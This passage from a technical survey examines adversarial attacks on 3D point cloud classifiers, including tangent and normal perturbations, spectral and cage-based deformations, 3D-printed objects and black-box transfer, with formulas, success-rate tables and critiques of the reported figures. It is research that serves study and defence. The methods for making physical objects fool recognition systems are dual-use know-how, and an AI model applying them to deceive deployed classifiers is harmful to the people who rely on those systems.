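Here $A(v)$ is the area around the vertex. When six equilateral triangles meet at a vertex and lie flat, their angles there sum to 360 degrees, so $K$ is zero. At the corner of a cube, three right angles sum to 270 degrees, so $K$ is positive. Rolling a flat sheet into a tube leaves $K$ at zero, so this term doesn't penalise it, but GeoA3's curvature term would.

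Miao and colleagues prove that two surfaces are ε-isometric if their Gaussian curvatures $K$ differ by less than ε everywhere. This result is weaker than it sounds, because stretching a flat sheet to twice its size doubles every length but leaves $K$ at zero. The theorem covers this case only because the definition of ε-isometric sets no limit on $n$. The curvature penalty discourages new peaks and dents but doesn't guarantee that lengths stay nearly the same. ε-ISO also uses Laplacian and edge penalties like those in Mesh Attack, but no Chamfer term.

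The table compares the two attacks with random samples of 1,024 points from the changed meshes. Miao and colleagues ran both attacks themselves.

| Network | Mesh Attack | ε-ISO |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.1% | 98.5% |
| PointNet++ | 94.8% | 99.6% |
| DGCNN | 66.8% | 84.2% |

ε-ISO also stayed closer to the original on PointNet, with a Chamfer distance of 0.0031 against 0.0054, although it doesn't minimise that distance. Its comparison with the older attacks is less reliable. The paper's main table lists the same success rates for the KNN attack and GeoA3 as Wen and colleagues had published, but another of its tables gives 32.2% and 40.9% on undefended PointNet, about twice as high, without explaining the difference.

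### Printed objects from every angle

A printed object can face the scanner at any angle, so a wrong label that depends on one orientation is of little use. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimises the attack over random rotations and other changes. Miao and colleagues search for the most harmful changes instead, in a method they call maxima over transformation (MaxOT):

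$$\min_{M'} \; \max_{T^* \subset T} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \in T^*} \, L\big(t(S(M')),\, y^*\big) + \beta \, \mathcal{R}(M', M)$$

Here $M$ is the original mesh, $M'$ the changed one, $S$ the sampling step and $y^*$ the target label. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $T$ contains all the allowed transformations, and $\mathcal{R}$ combines the geometric penalties. The attack first looks for a small set of transformations, $T^*$, that make the target label least likely. It picks promising starting points with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the loss, and refines each one by gradient steps. It then adjusts the mesh to make the attack work under all the transformations in $T^*$.

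When Miao and colleagues rotated the objects, MaxOT succeeded 82.5% of the time on PointNet and EOT 76.2%. Both rates are well below the 98.5% without rotation. They then 3D-printed 50 objects made with MaxOT and the corresponding 50 made with EOT. After scanning, the success rates on PointNet were 80.1% for MaxOT and 72.4% for EOT.

The printed objects were picked at random from the rotation test. The paper doesn't specify whether the selection included failed attacks. If it did, printing barely lowered the success rate, since 80.1% is close to 82.5%. If it included only successes, about a fifth of them failed after printing. The exact figures, 80.12% and 72.36%, don't correspond to whole numbers of objects out of 50, so they may be averages over several samples per scan. The gap between the two methods is about four objects, which could be chance.

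Lou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Hide in Thicket*, apply a similar idea to attacks on point clouds. They identify three parts of an attack that 3D printing removes: outliers, point movements that leave the shape unchanged, and changes to the position, angle or size of the whole object. Before each step, their method adds points to the cloud, searches for the rotation, shift and scaling that most weaken the attack, applies them, and then selects as many evenly spread points as the original cloud had. Changes that work only with particular points or in one orientation tend to fail at this stage, so the attack has to rely on changing the shape. They report that printed and rescanned objects fooled the classifier.

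*Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) also deforms the shape, using a coarse cage around the object. Such deformations should survive resampling better than shifts of individual points. The teams of Tsai, Wen, Zhang and Miao reported their success rates for printed objects in 2022 or earlier, and only against PointNet and PointNet++, so those rates are a poor guide to how well printed objects would fool newer classifiers.

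## How have later attacks changed the idea of an unnoticeable change?

The KNN attack and GeoA3 allow points to move in almost any direction and penalise the result. Many later attacks restrict the movement, or penalise it using a different description of the shape. These attacks are based on different assumptions about what people overlook. Some keep points on the surface but allow uneven spacing, while others keep the spacing but let the surface move slightly. The evidence that such changes are hard to notice comes mostly from distance measures, each of which favours some kinds of change over others.

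### Sliding along the surface

Huang and colleagues introduced the shape-invariant attack in 2022. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attack removes the part of the gradient that points along the surface normal, so each point moves only within its tangent plane. The KNN attack can do much the same for inward moves. Liu and colleagues' projection onto the mesh has the same aim, but the shape-invariant attack needs only the normals, which an attacker can estimate from a scan.

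On flat areas, this keeps the shape intact but makes the spacing between points uneven, which a person may notice in a cloud of only 1,024 points.

Where the surface is curved, moving a point along the tangent plane also takes it off the surface. On a sphere of radius 0.2, a point that moves 0.1 along the plane ends up about 0.024 above the surface. The attack is therefore only approximately shape-invariant, and works best on flat areas or with short movements.

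Zhang and colleagues' own attack, the Curvature-Invariant Method, tries to correct this by letting points move inwards along the normal but not outwards. The point above the sphere can then return to the surface. This helps only where the surface bulges outwards. Inside a bowl, a sliding point ends up beneath the surface and would have to move outwards to return.

The method also tries to move points in the direction in which the surface bends least. It takes the covariance matrix that GeoA3 uses to find normals, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \lambda_3$ and eigenvectors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. Within the tangent plane, it allows movement only along

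$$x' = \begin{cases} e_2 & \text{if } \lambda_2 / \sqrt{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2} < 0.3 \\[4pt] \dfrac{\lambda_2 e_1 + \lambda_1 e_2}{\sqrt{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ measure how widely the neighbours spread, but Zhang and colleagues treat them as the largest and smallest curvature of the surface. In the earlier example of a flat patch with 16 neighbours at a distance of 0.05, both are 0.02, even though the patch has no curvature. On a thin rod, the neighbours spread mostly along its length, so the formula would give the straight direction the largest curvature.

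The method still did better than its rivals in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In untargeted attacks on PointNet, it succeeded 96.3% of the time, compared with 94.2% for the shape-invariant attack and 92.5% for GeoA3. Its Hausdorff distance was also lower, at 0.0329 compared with 0.0345 and 0.0347 respectively, and its change in Gaussian curvature was 22% smaller than GeoA3's. These tests used only five steps, which may explain why GeoA3 did not reach the 100% it had in Wen and colleagues' much longer searches. They did not include the KNN attack.

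The tangent-plane rule produced most of the benefit. On its own, it reduced the change in Gaussian curvature by about 20%, while the rule against outward movement had almost no effect. Given the problem with the eigenvalues, it is unclear whether the improvement comes from following the curvature or simply from limiting each point to fewer directions.

### Moving along the normal

*Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Liu and Hu, 2021) takes the opposite approach. Its Imperceptible Transfer Attack (ITA) moves each point $p_i$ only along its normal $n_i$, by a distance $\delta_i$:

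$$p'_i = p_i + \delta_i\, n_i \qquad |\delta_i| < B$$

Liu and Hu set the limit $B$ to 0.02 and estimate each normal from 20 neighbours. Like GeoA3, ITA uses cross-entropy and penalises Chamfer and Hausdorff distance, but it has no curvature term.

They argue that moving points along the normals resembles slightly enlarging or shrinking the object. The points hardly move sideways, so they don't bunch together or leave gaps. The limit also keeps the difference in height between neighbouring points small.

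This works as intended only if neighbouring points move together, which no term in the attack directly requires. The limit prevents tall spikes but still allows a bumpy surface. For example, if two neighbouring points on a flat surface are 0.055 apart, and one rises by almost 0.02 while the other sinks by the same amount, the line between them slopes at about 36 degrees.

In Liu and Hu's tests, ITA reached 100% targeted success with less distortion than GeoA3 on all five measures and all five networks. On PointNet, geometric regularity $R$ was 0.067 for ITA and 0.097 for GeoA3. The comparison did not include the KNN attack.

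Their fifth measure is the point-to-plane distance, which counts only movement off the original surface:

$$D_m = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p' \in P'} \big((p' - p) \cdot n_p\big)^2$$

Here $p$ is the original point nearest to $p'$. This measure ignores sideways movement on a flat surface, so it should give tangent attacks better scores than ITA. The reported value for ITA on PointNet is 0.0927, but shifts of less than 0.02 can't produce an average above 0.0004. Liu and Hu must have used a different scale or formula, so only the ranking is informative.

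They also tested GeoA3 with the same limit as ITA on how far each point could move. With a limit of 0.01, ITA succeeded 93% of the time and GeoA3 79%. With a limit of 0.02, the rates were 100% and 88%, and both attacks reached 100% at 0.04. GeoA3 can move points in any direction, so it could have made any of ITA's movements. Restricting the direction may make a successful attack easier to find, and GeoA3's curvature penalty may also hold it back. GeoA3's lower success rate therefore doesn't show that the strongest attacks move points along the normal.

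The other part of ITA is designed to make the attack work on networks the attacker can't inspect. It trains a small transformation model, $T$, made of two linear layers, to undo the attack. The training alternates between two steps:

1. ITA adjusts the cloud so that the classifier gives the target label both to the cloud itself and to the version that $T$ has transformed.
2. It then adjusts $T$ so that the classifier gives the transformed adversarial cloud its correct label again. $T$ must also keep the clean cloud recognisable and not move the points too far.

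Training runs for ten rounds, each with 500 updates to the cloud and 50 to $T$. In Liu and Hu's examples, the resulting $T$ combines shifts, rotations and shears. ITA then attacks the classifier through the trained $T$ to make the final adversarial cloud. With $T$, attacks built on PointNet succeeded against PointNet++ 54.6% of the time, up from 14.6% without it.

### Which direction is harder to notice?

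In *Imperceptible 3D Point Cloud Attacks on Lattice-based Barycentric Coordinates*, Tang, Du and colleagues tested both directions under the same conditions. They ran untargeted attacks on ModelNet40, and every attack reached 100% success. Their table includes PointConv, a network that adapts image convolutions to point clouds.

| Network | Hausdorff distance, tangent | Hausdorff distance, normal | Change in curvature, tangent | Change in curvature, normal |
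|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.0260 | 0.0041 | 0.0027 | 0.0056 |
| PointNet++ | 0.0238 | 0.0071 | 0.0106 | 0.0353 |
| DGCNN | 0.0169 | 0.0052 | 0.0067 | 0.0097 |
| PointConv | 0.0178 | 0.0048 | 0.0058 | 0.0190 |

"Tangent" is the shape-invariant attack and "normal" is ITA. ITA kept points closer to the original cloud on every network, but changed the curvature more. Its $R$ was also lower throughout, so even two measures of smoothness can rank the attacks differently.

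The shape-invariant attack changed curvature less than GeoA3 on three of the four networks, but its Hausdorff distance was roughly three to five times as large. ITA had a smaller Hausdorff distance than GeoA3 on three networks, but changed curvature more on all four. The curvature result conflicts with Liu and Hu's claim that moving points along the normal preserves curvature better than GeoA3, even without a curvature penalty. The two groups used different goals and settings, so the result may depend on those choices.

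The better direction probably also depends on how a person views the cloud, though neither group tested this with people. Uneven spacing is visible when each point appears as a separate dot, but disappears if software draws a smooth surface through the points. A shaded surface would make small bumps easier to see, however.

According to Tang and colleagues, a 2023 attack from their group lets points move approximately along the normal or the tangent plane, instead of choosing one direction for every point.

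### Separating broad shape from fine detail

Another approach treats the coordinates of a cloud as a signal, much as audio software splits a sound into low and high frequencies. The attacker links each point to its nearest neighbours, which turns the cloud into a graph. If $A$ is the matrix of links and $D$ the diagonal matrix with the number of links for each point, the graph Laplacian is

$$L = D - A$$

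Its eigenvectors are patterns of values over the points. Low-frequency patterns change slowly from one neighbour to the next, and high-frequency patterns change quickly. With these patterns as the columns of a matrix $U$, an attacker can convert the cloud into frequency coefficients, change them by $\Delta$, and convert the result back:

$$\hat P = U^\top P \qquad P' = U(\hat P + \Delta)$$

Hu, Liu and Hu's graph spectral domain attack (GSDA), from 2022, changes the point cloud's graph spectral coefficients. Changing a low-frequency coefficient gently bends or stretches a large part of the object, while changing a high-frequency one adds fine roughness, so an attacker can choose which kind of change to make.

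Liu and Hu, in *Explicitly Perceiving and Preserving the Local Geometric Structures*, object that these patterns extend over the whole object. A coefficient doesn't show whether a fine detail is on an aircraft's nose or its tail. Their Multi-grained Geometry-aware Attack (MGA) uses local filters instead. It starts with an operator that averages each point with its neighbours:

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}(I + \tilde A) \qquad \Psi_0 = I - T \qquad \Psi_m = T^{2^{m-1}} - T^{2^m}$$

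Here $\tilde A$ is the matrix of links after adjustment for how many links each point has. Repeated averaging spreads information over a wider area, so each filter $\Psi_m$ compares the cloud at two levels of smoothing. MGA then penalises differences between the filtered original and the filtered adversarial cloud:

$$\lVert \Psi_m P - \Psi_m P' \rVert_2^2$$

It uses ten scales and applies the filters up to four times in succession. These penalties replace the Chamfer and Hausdorff terms completely.

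If every point has the same number of links, the simplest filter, $\Psi_0$, gives half the offset between a point and the average position of its neighbours. Raising one point by 0.02 changes $\Psi_0$ at that point by 0.01, and raising it twice as far doubles the change. This penalty therefore keeps growing for tall spikes, while GeoA3's curvature term levels off. Sliding the point sideways by 0.02 also changes $\Psi_0$ by 0.01, but on a flat patch it doesn't affect GeoA3's curvature term. Raising all the points together leaves $\Psi_0$ unchanged.

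In Liu and Hu's formula, $\Psi_0$ captures high frequencies, because subtracting a local average removes slow variation and leaves fast variation. The filters with larger $m$ respond to broader features. Liu and Hu describe $\Psi_0$ as capturing low frequencies, but this discrepancy doesn't affect the penalty, which adds up all the scales.

In targeted attacks on PointNet, MGA reached 100% success with a Hausdorff distance of 0.0046, compared with 0.0205 for the shape-invariant attack and 0.0031 for GSDA. On DGCNN, MGA had the lowest Hausdorff distance, at 0.0049, compared with 0.0054 and 0.0140 for the other two. It also had the smallest Chamfer distance on both networks. Liu and Hu didn't compare MGA with GeoA3 or the KNN attack, so these results don't show an improvement over either.

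MGA needed the repeated filtering to keep its Hausdorff distance low. With only one layer of filters, the distance on PointNet rose to 0.0317, higher than the shape-invariant attack's. With two scales instead of ten, it rose to 0.0630.

The Geometry-Dependent Attack of Liu, Hu and Li (2023) also accounts for local differences by treating flat regions and contours separately, because a disturbance that is obvious on a flat surface may be harder to see where the shape already changes sharply.

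### Maps and cells

A surface is a 2-manifold, meaning that it is two-dimensional even when it bends through three-dimensional space. A 2024 attack from Tang's group uses this by mapping the point cloud onto a simple shape, such as a sphere or a plane. It then penalises how far each point moves on that map, in addition to the usual distances.

A mug with a handle can't be mapped continuously and one-to-one onto a sphere, because it has a hole that a sphere lacks. Even a shape without a hole may have to stretch a lot to fit if it is complicated. Equal movements on the sphere can then represent very different movements on the object.

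In Tang and colleagues' later comparison, adding this manifold constraint to a Carlini-Wagner attack gave a smaller Hausdorff distance than GeoA3 on all four networks, but a larger change in curvature. On PointNet, the distance was 0.0026, compared with 0.0050 for GeoA3, and the curvature change was 0.0129, compared with 0.0040. Keeping points close on the map evidently doesn't ensure that the surface keeps its curvature.

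Their newer method avoids a single map for the whole object. It divides the space around the cloud into tetrahedra, or cells with four corners, and describes each point $p$ as a weighted average of the corners $v_j$ of its cell:

$$p = \sum_{j=1}^{4} b_j v_j \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{4} b_j = 1$$

The weights $b_j$ are barycentric coordinates, like those that Mesh Attack uses for triangles. The attack penalises the change in these weights, averaged within each cell and summed over the cells. Before the attack, the method splits the one-third of cells with the highest combined curvature and density. It then adjusts the corners to spread the points more evenly inside the cells.

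Despite its geometric motivation, this penalty is closely related to ordinary distance. Once the cells are fixed, the weights change in proportion to the point's movement. If a point moves 0.01 towards a corner along the cell's height, that corner's weight rises by 0.05 in a cell 0.2 high and by 0.1 in a cell 0.1 high. The method therefore penalises the same movement more strongly in a smaller cell, but it doesn't compare normals or curvature before and after the attack. The object's shape affects the penalty only through the shape and size of the cells.

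On ModelNet40, the Carlini-Wagner version beat GeoA3 on all six distortion measures for all four networks. The comparison did not include the KNN attack.

Some of this advantage has nothing to do with the cells, as a separate test on PointNet shows.

| Attack on PointNet | Hausdorff distance | Change in curvature |
|---|---|---|
| GeoA3 | 0.0050 | 0.0040 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack, no cells | 0.0032 | 0.0040 |
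| With cells, before splitting and adjustment | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |
| With cells, after splitting and adjustment | 0.0025 | 0.0022 |

The attack without cells had a smaller Hausdorff distance than GeoA3 and about the same change in curvature. Adding cells improved both measures, especially curvature. Splitting and adjusting the cells made only a small further difference.

### Where on the object should the change go?

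Lou and colleagues' *Hide in Thicket* places its changes in complex parts of an object, where they are supposed to be harder to see. Tang and colleagues' method tends to do the opposite. It splits cells where curvature and density are high, and the smaller cells increase the penalty for moving points there.

An attack might change complex areas because their other details can hide a small bump, or avoid them because they may contain the edge or joint that makes an object recognisable. Edge-aware attacks, such as one that Wang and co-workers published in 2025, take sharp edges into account for this reason.

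GeoA3's curvature term already tends to penalise changes less in complex areas. In the flat-patch example, lifting one point by 0.02 raised its $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.37. On a rough patch, where half of the neighbours start 0.03 above the point and half 0.03 below it, the same lift changes $\kappa$ only from 0.51 to 0.45. Because the penalty squares this change, it is about 35 times smaller for that point than on the flat patch.

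A person might still notice the bump on the rough patch. The formula averages the neighbours' positions, so part of the change cancels out. A low curvature penalty could therefore reflect a weakness in the measure, so an attack designed to hide changes in complex regions needs to be tested with human viewers.

### Moving only a few points

Even a very small movement of all 1,024 points changes the whole cloud. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, instead tried to leave as many points as possible untouched. They give each point a switch $a_i$, which is 1 if the point may move and 0 if it must stay in place. With $e_i$ as the shift of point $i$, the attack solves

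$$\min_{a,\,E}\; \lambda_1 \lVert a \rVert_0 + \lambda_2\, D(P,P') \qquad p'_i = p_i + a_i e_i$$

subject to the network giving a wrong label. Here $E$ is the set of all the shifts, and $\lVert a \rVert_0$ is the number of switches set to 1. Checking every possible selection would take far too long, so Kim and colleagues let each $a_i$ take any value between 0 and 1 and penalise the sum of these values. They also replace the condition on the label with a loss, as in the Carlini-Wagner framework. Gradient descent can then choose the points and their shifts together. At the end, every point with a nonzero $a_i$ counts as moved.

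In untargeted attacks on PointNet, Kim and colleagues' method succeeded on 89.4% of ModelNet40 objects and moved an average of 36 points. An untargeted version of Xiang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 85.9% and moved 967 points. Against DGCNN, Kim and colleagues' method succeeded less often, on 62.2% of objects, and moved 107 points. They discuss GeoA3 and the KNN attack but don't test them, so their results don't show that their method distorts objects less than either.

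An attack that moves only a few points can still keep them close to the original cloud. On PointNet, the average Chamfer distance was 0.000155, using Kim and colleagues' formula, which doesn't square the distances. Spread over the 36 moved points, this is about 0.004 per point. The farthest points were about 0.019 from the original cloud on average, still much less than the usual gap between neighbouring points.

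The attack also works on real scans, where a few displaced points can look like ordinary scanner noise. On ScanObjectNN, a collection of scanned indoor objects, it fooled PointNet 91.7% of the time by moving 34 points. Kim and colleagues argue that people couldn't tell these changes from realistic noise, but they base this on their own inspection of the examples.

About half of the selected points were critical points, and about 80% were either critical points or among the five nearest neighbours of one. This match is weaker than the nearly identical one reported in *Understanding Key Point Cloud Features*. Starting the search from the critical points reduced the number of moved points on ScanObjectNN from 37 to 29. But it also lowered the success rate slightly and made the Chamfer distance almost nine times as large, so moving fewer points does not necessarily make the change less noticeable.

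### Changing the object as a whole

An attacker can also leave every detail of the shape intact and turn the object. Tang and colleagues describe a 2020 attack by Zhao and co-workers that uses simple rotations instead of moving points individually. For a rotation matrix $Q$, every point follows the same rule:

$$p'_i = Q\,p_i \qquad Q^\top Q = I$$

Rotating a point cloud keeps the distances between its points the same, so measures of local shape, such as kNN distance and geometric regularity, don't change at all. Measures that compare positions with the original cloud can still show a large change. If a point is 1 unit from the axis, a 10-degree turn moves it by 0.17, far beyond ITA's limit of 0.02. Yet a person may see nothing wrong with a chair that faces a slightly different way.

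In *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) change a shape through its internal structure. The medial axis transform describes an object as a collection of the largest spheres that fit inside it. For example, a row of small spheres would describe a long, thin chair leg, and larger ones would describe a thick cushion. Changing a sphere moves a whole part of the surface.

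MAT-Adv uses a neural network to convert a cloud into 128 spheres, each with a centre, a radius and a list of extra features. The attack changes these values, and a second network turns the spheres back into a cloud by drawing eight points from each. At every step, MAT-Adv switches off the changes to a random half of the spheres so that the result doesn't depend on only a few of them. Penalties on the Chamfer distance and on the changes to the spheres keep the new shape close to the original.

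Even without an attack, the conversion replaces every point, but four networks were at most 1.2 percentage points less accurate on the reconstructed clouds than on the originals.

MAT-Adv succeeds less often than the KNN attack on the network it targets, but more often on other networks. Against PointNet on ShapeNet Part, a dataset of 16 object classes, MAT-Adv with a movement limit of 0.18 succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the KNN attack. Its clouds fooled PointNet++ 29.9% of the time, compared with 17.4% for those from the KNN attack.

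Tang and colleagues compare MAT-Adv's distortion with that of two other attacks designed for transfer, but not with that of the KNN attack or GeoA3, so they don't show that it is less noticeable than either of those. On PointNet, MAT-Adv changed curvature the least, but PF-Attack had a smaller Hausdorff distance and more even spacing. MAT-Adv's movement limit is also nine times ITA's, so it relies on people accepting a visibly different but plausible object.

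## What must the attacker know about the model and the data?

The KNN attack and GeoA3 are white-box attacks, which require knowledge of the network's internals that someone attacking a commercial product would rarely have. Other attacks need less access. Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), in *AdvPC*, attack a substitute network and try to make the resulting adversarial clouds work on other networks. *LG-GAN* (2020) trains a generator, a network that produces adversarial clouds directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G&G Attack*, combine a substitute network with queries to the real one.

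| Attack | Access to a network | Goal in the main tests | Normals or mesh | Points changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-moving attack (2018) | Gradients | Targeted | Neither | All may move |
| Saliency maps | Gradients | Untargeted | Neither | Removes selected points |
| KNN attack | Gradients | Both | Normals that point outwards | All may move |
| GeoA3 | Gradients | Targeted | Estimates normals | All may move |
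| Mesh Attack | Gradients | Targeted | Mesh | All vertices may move |
| Imperceptible Transfer Attack (ITA) | Gradients of a substitute | Targeted | Estimates normals | All may move |
| AdvPC | Gradients of a substitute | Untargeted | Neither | All may move |
| LG-GAN | A network to train the generator against | Targeted | Neither | Rebuilds the whole cloud |
| G&G Attack | Gradients of a substitute, and confidence scores from queries | Untargeted | Estimates normals and curvature | All at first, then selected points |

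### Why white-box attacks rarely carry over

An attacker who follows one network's gradients finds a change that this network handles badly. Another network has learned different features, so the same change may barely affect it. Xiang and colleagues tested this by giving four other networks the point clouds they had made to fool PointNet. Hardly any of the clouds produced the chosen target label on these networks, so the team counted any wrong label as a success.

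| Network tested | Moved points | Three added clusters | Three added airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 3.9% | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| DGCNN | 1.9% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| PointNet, trained with altered copies of the data | 3.0% | 46.5% | 34.5% |
| PointNet, different starting weights | 5.5% | 48.3% | 39.2% |

In the last row, a PointNet of the same design, trained from different random weights, still resisted 94.5% of the clouds with moved points, so differences in architecture can't be the whole explanation. Added shapes transferred to other PointNets much better, perhaps because the attack places them where objects of the target class have their critical points.

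The low rates don't seem to be due only to a narrow margin of success. The loss of Xiang and colleagues stops pushing the logits apart as soon as the label changes, but when Hamdi and colleagues reran that attack with a required lead of 30 between the logits, it still fooled other networks only 11.5% of the time on average. The KNN attack, with its usual lead of 15, averaged 8.9%.

Even these figures may overstate how well the attacks transfer. Hamdi and colleagues count every mislabelled cloud, and their networks already mislabel between 6.3% and 8.5% of unchanged objects. The KNN attack's 8.9% is barely above that range. Its result also casts doubt on Liu and Hu's claim that preserving an object's geometry makes attacks transfer better. The KNN attack penalises stray points and the point-moving attack does not, yet the KNN attack transferred slightly less well.

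Different networks rely partly on the same points. Chen and colleagues report that when the points of a cloud are ranked by their importance to each network, two networks share about 62% of their top 30%, and three share about 34%. If the points were chosen at random, the overlap would be 30% for two networks and 9% for three. An attacker can therefore learn something useful from a substitute network, but has to avoid relying on its peculiarities.

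### Adding an autoencoder to the loss

AdvPC does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the cloud from that list. Because the autoencoder is trained on ordinary objects, it tends to rebuild an odd-looking cloud as an ordinary one, which can undo an attack. In *Geometric Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Clouds*, Lang, Kotlicki and Avidan (2020) passed clouds from Xiang and colleagues' point-moving attack through an autoencoder, and the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 1%.

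AdvPC therefore looks for a change that fools the classifier both before and after the autoencoder has rebuilt the cloud. With $F$ as the classifier, $G$ as the autoencoder and $f$ as the misclassification loss, it minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\, f\big(F(P')\big) + \gamma\, f\big(F(G(P'))\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_i \lVert p'_i - p_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The first term is the usual attack on the substitute. The second term rewards only changes that the autoencoder preserves. These are more likely to be changes to the shape that also affect other networks. Hamdi and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.25 because the second term tends to lower the success rate on the substitute.

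The condition on the right limits how far each coordinate can change. The table gives untargeted success rates with $\epsilon$ at 0.18. PointNet++ appears in two versions, one that groups neighbouring points at several scales and one that uses a single scale.

| Substitute | Network tested | Point-moving attack | KNN attack | AdvPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | PointNet++, several scales | 8.4% | 9.6% | 20.4% |
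| PointNet | DGCNN | 6.8% | 6.0% | 22.4% |
| DGCNN | PointNet | 9.2% | 7.2% | 19.6% |
| DGCNN | PointNet++, several scales | 11.2% | 9.6% | 46.0% |
| DGCNN | PointNet++, single scale | 31.2% | 14.0% | 64.4% |

Across all pairs of networks and limits, AdvPC averaged 24.9%. The choice of substitute made a large difference. DGCNN was the best substitute, although it was also the hardest network to attack directly. Allowing more movement usually helped much less. When Hamdi and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to 0.45, AdvPC's rate from DGCNN to single-scale PointNet++ stayed at 64.4%, although its rate from DGCNN to PointNet rose to 32.8%.

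The limit of 0.18 is already generous. It applies to each coordinate separately, so a point can move by up to 0.31, about three times as far as the KNN attack normally allows. AdvPC's wrong labels also tend to be close to the right ones. In one example, the rebuilt version of an attacked toilet looks like a chair. Some of its successes may therefore be confusions between similar classes.

AdvPC needs no information about the target network, but it needs suitable data. Hamdi and colleagues used ModelNet40 to train the autoencoder, the substitutes and the networks they tested. An attacker who didn't know what kind of objects the target network was trained on might do worse.

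### Making the attack survive a transformation

ITA uses a transformation model $T$, meant to undo the attack, rather than an autoencoder. Liu and Hu also added $T$ to GeoA3, which lets readers separate the effect of $T$ from that of moving points along their normals.

| Substitute | Network tested | GeoA3 | ITA without $T$ | GeoA3 with $T$ | ITA with $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | PointNet++ | 11.6% | 14.6% | 49.3% | 54.6% |
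| PointNet | DGCNN | 2.6% | 4.4% | 40.8% | 42.2% |
| PointNet++ | PointNet | 9.5% | 11.7% | 37.6% | 42.4% |
| DGCNN | PointNet | 12.5% | 18.7% | 62.3% | 67.1% |
| DGCNN | PointNet++ | 24.2% | 29.9% | 70.0% | 76.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from $T$. Adding it raises GeoA3's rate by 28 to 50 percentage points, while switching from GeoA3 to ITA adds at most 7. An attacker who already has GeoA3 could therefore gain most of the benefit by adding $T$, without changing the direction in which points move.

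Training $T$ also works better than choosing transformations at random. When Liu and Hu transferred ITA attacks from PointNet to PointNet++, the success rate was 31.3% with random shifts, rotations, shears and noise applied to the whole cloud, and 38.4% with them applied to each point separately. Both rates are well below the rate with the trained $T$.

These rates are hard to compare with AdvPC's, although they look much higher. Liu and Hu run targeted attacks and define success as fooling the network, but they don't say whether the second network has to give the target label. They also choose objects that the networks classify correctly, so ordinary mistakes should inflate their rates less than AdvPC's. Their transfer tests include neither AdvPC nor the KNN attack.

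The method is slow because it trains a new $T$ for each cloud. The training and final attack together take 6,000 steps, slightly more than GeoA3 takes without $T$.

### Training a generator instead of searching

*LG-GAN* avoids this search for each new object. The attacker trains a generator once, and the generator can then turn a clean cloud into an adversarial one in a single pass. Its inputs are the cloud and the target label, so one generator can target any class.

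Several branches in the generator extract features from the cloud at different levels of detail. A separate label encoder converts the target label into numbers and mixes them into these features at several stages. A decoder then turns the result back into coordinates. During training, the generator learns to make the classifier output the target label while keeping the changes to the cloud small.

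The computation therefore moves from the attack to the training, which suits an attacker who wants to alter many objects quickly. The attacker still needs a network to train against and a collection of suitable objects. A generator also makes only one attempt at each object, whereas a search can continue if the object is difficult.

According to Hamdi and colleagues, trained attackers for images tend to transfer better than searches but succeed less often on the network they were built for. They designed AdvPC to combine the strengths of both by using a trained autoencoder inside a separate search for each cloud. When they replaced the search with a trained attacker, they found the success rate "less than satisfactory".

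### Querying the real network

An attacker can also send clouds to the real network and use its answers to improve the attack. The G&G Attack ("general and geometry-aware") requires the network to return confidence scores, because a bare label wouldn't show whether a small change had helped. To save queries, it does most of the work on a substitute PointNet:

1. An autoencoder rebuilds the cloud, and the attack uses the substitute's gradients to push the rebuilt cloud towards a wrong label.
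2. The attack ranks the original points by their importance to the substitute and changes the most important ones.
3. It merges the two changed clouds, thins the result to the original number of points, and tests it on the substitute and on a second network.
4. It queries the real network while moving selected points in directions based on gradients, normals and curvature.

The ranking in step 2 combines two scores. One uses the gradient, the local curvature and the distance from the centre. The other is the integrated gradient, which shrinks the cloud to its centre $c$, expands it again in $m$ steps, and averages the gradient for each point along the way:

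$$S_i = (p_i - c) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(c + \tfrac{k}{m}(P - c)\big)}{\partial p_i}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score for a class. Averaging over the whole expansion can reveal points that matter at some stage even if their final gradient is zero. The attack takes the 200 highest-ranked points under each score and combines the two sets.

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues give an average of 7.84 queries per attack, but every figure in their tables is higher.

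| Network attacked | Success rate | Average queries | Success rate without step 4's geometric search | Success rate without the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 79.0% | 34.4 | 61.5% | 13.8% |
| DGCNN | 97.2% | 8.8 | 66.6% | 33.9% |
| CurveNet | 95.3% | 9.7 | 63.1% | 35.7% |
| PointCNN | 81.4% | 8.3 | 78.2% | 57.7% |

The autoencoder contributes more than the geometric search on every network. Without the autoencoder, the attack also needs 88 to 116 queries on average, so the low query counts depend on starting from a cloud that already transfers well.

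Against PointNet++, a query-based version of the shape-invariant attack used only 4.2 queries, fewer than Chen and colleagues' G&G Attack, which they state needs fewer queries than its rivals. The shape-invariant attack succeeded just 8.4% of the time and hardly changed the clouds. The G&G Attack's Chamfer distance was about 10,000 times as large, so its higher success rate comes partly from making much larger changes.

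### What the attacks assume about the data

The standard ModelNet40 clouds are convenient for an attacker because they are complete and evenly sampled, and the ones Xiang and colleagues used also all face the same way. A real scanner captures only the side of an object that faces it, samples some areas more densely than others, and may include part of the background.

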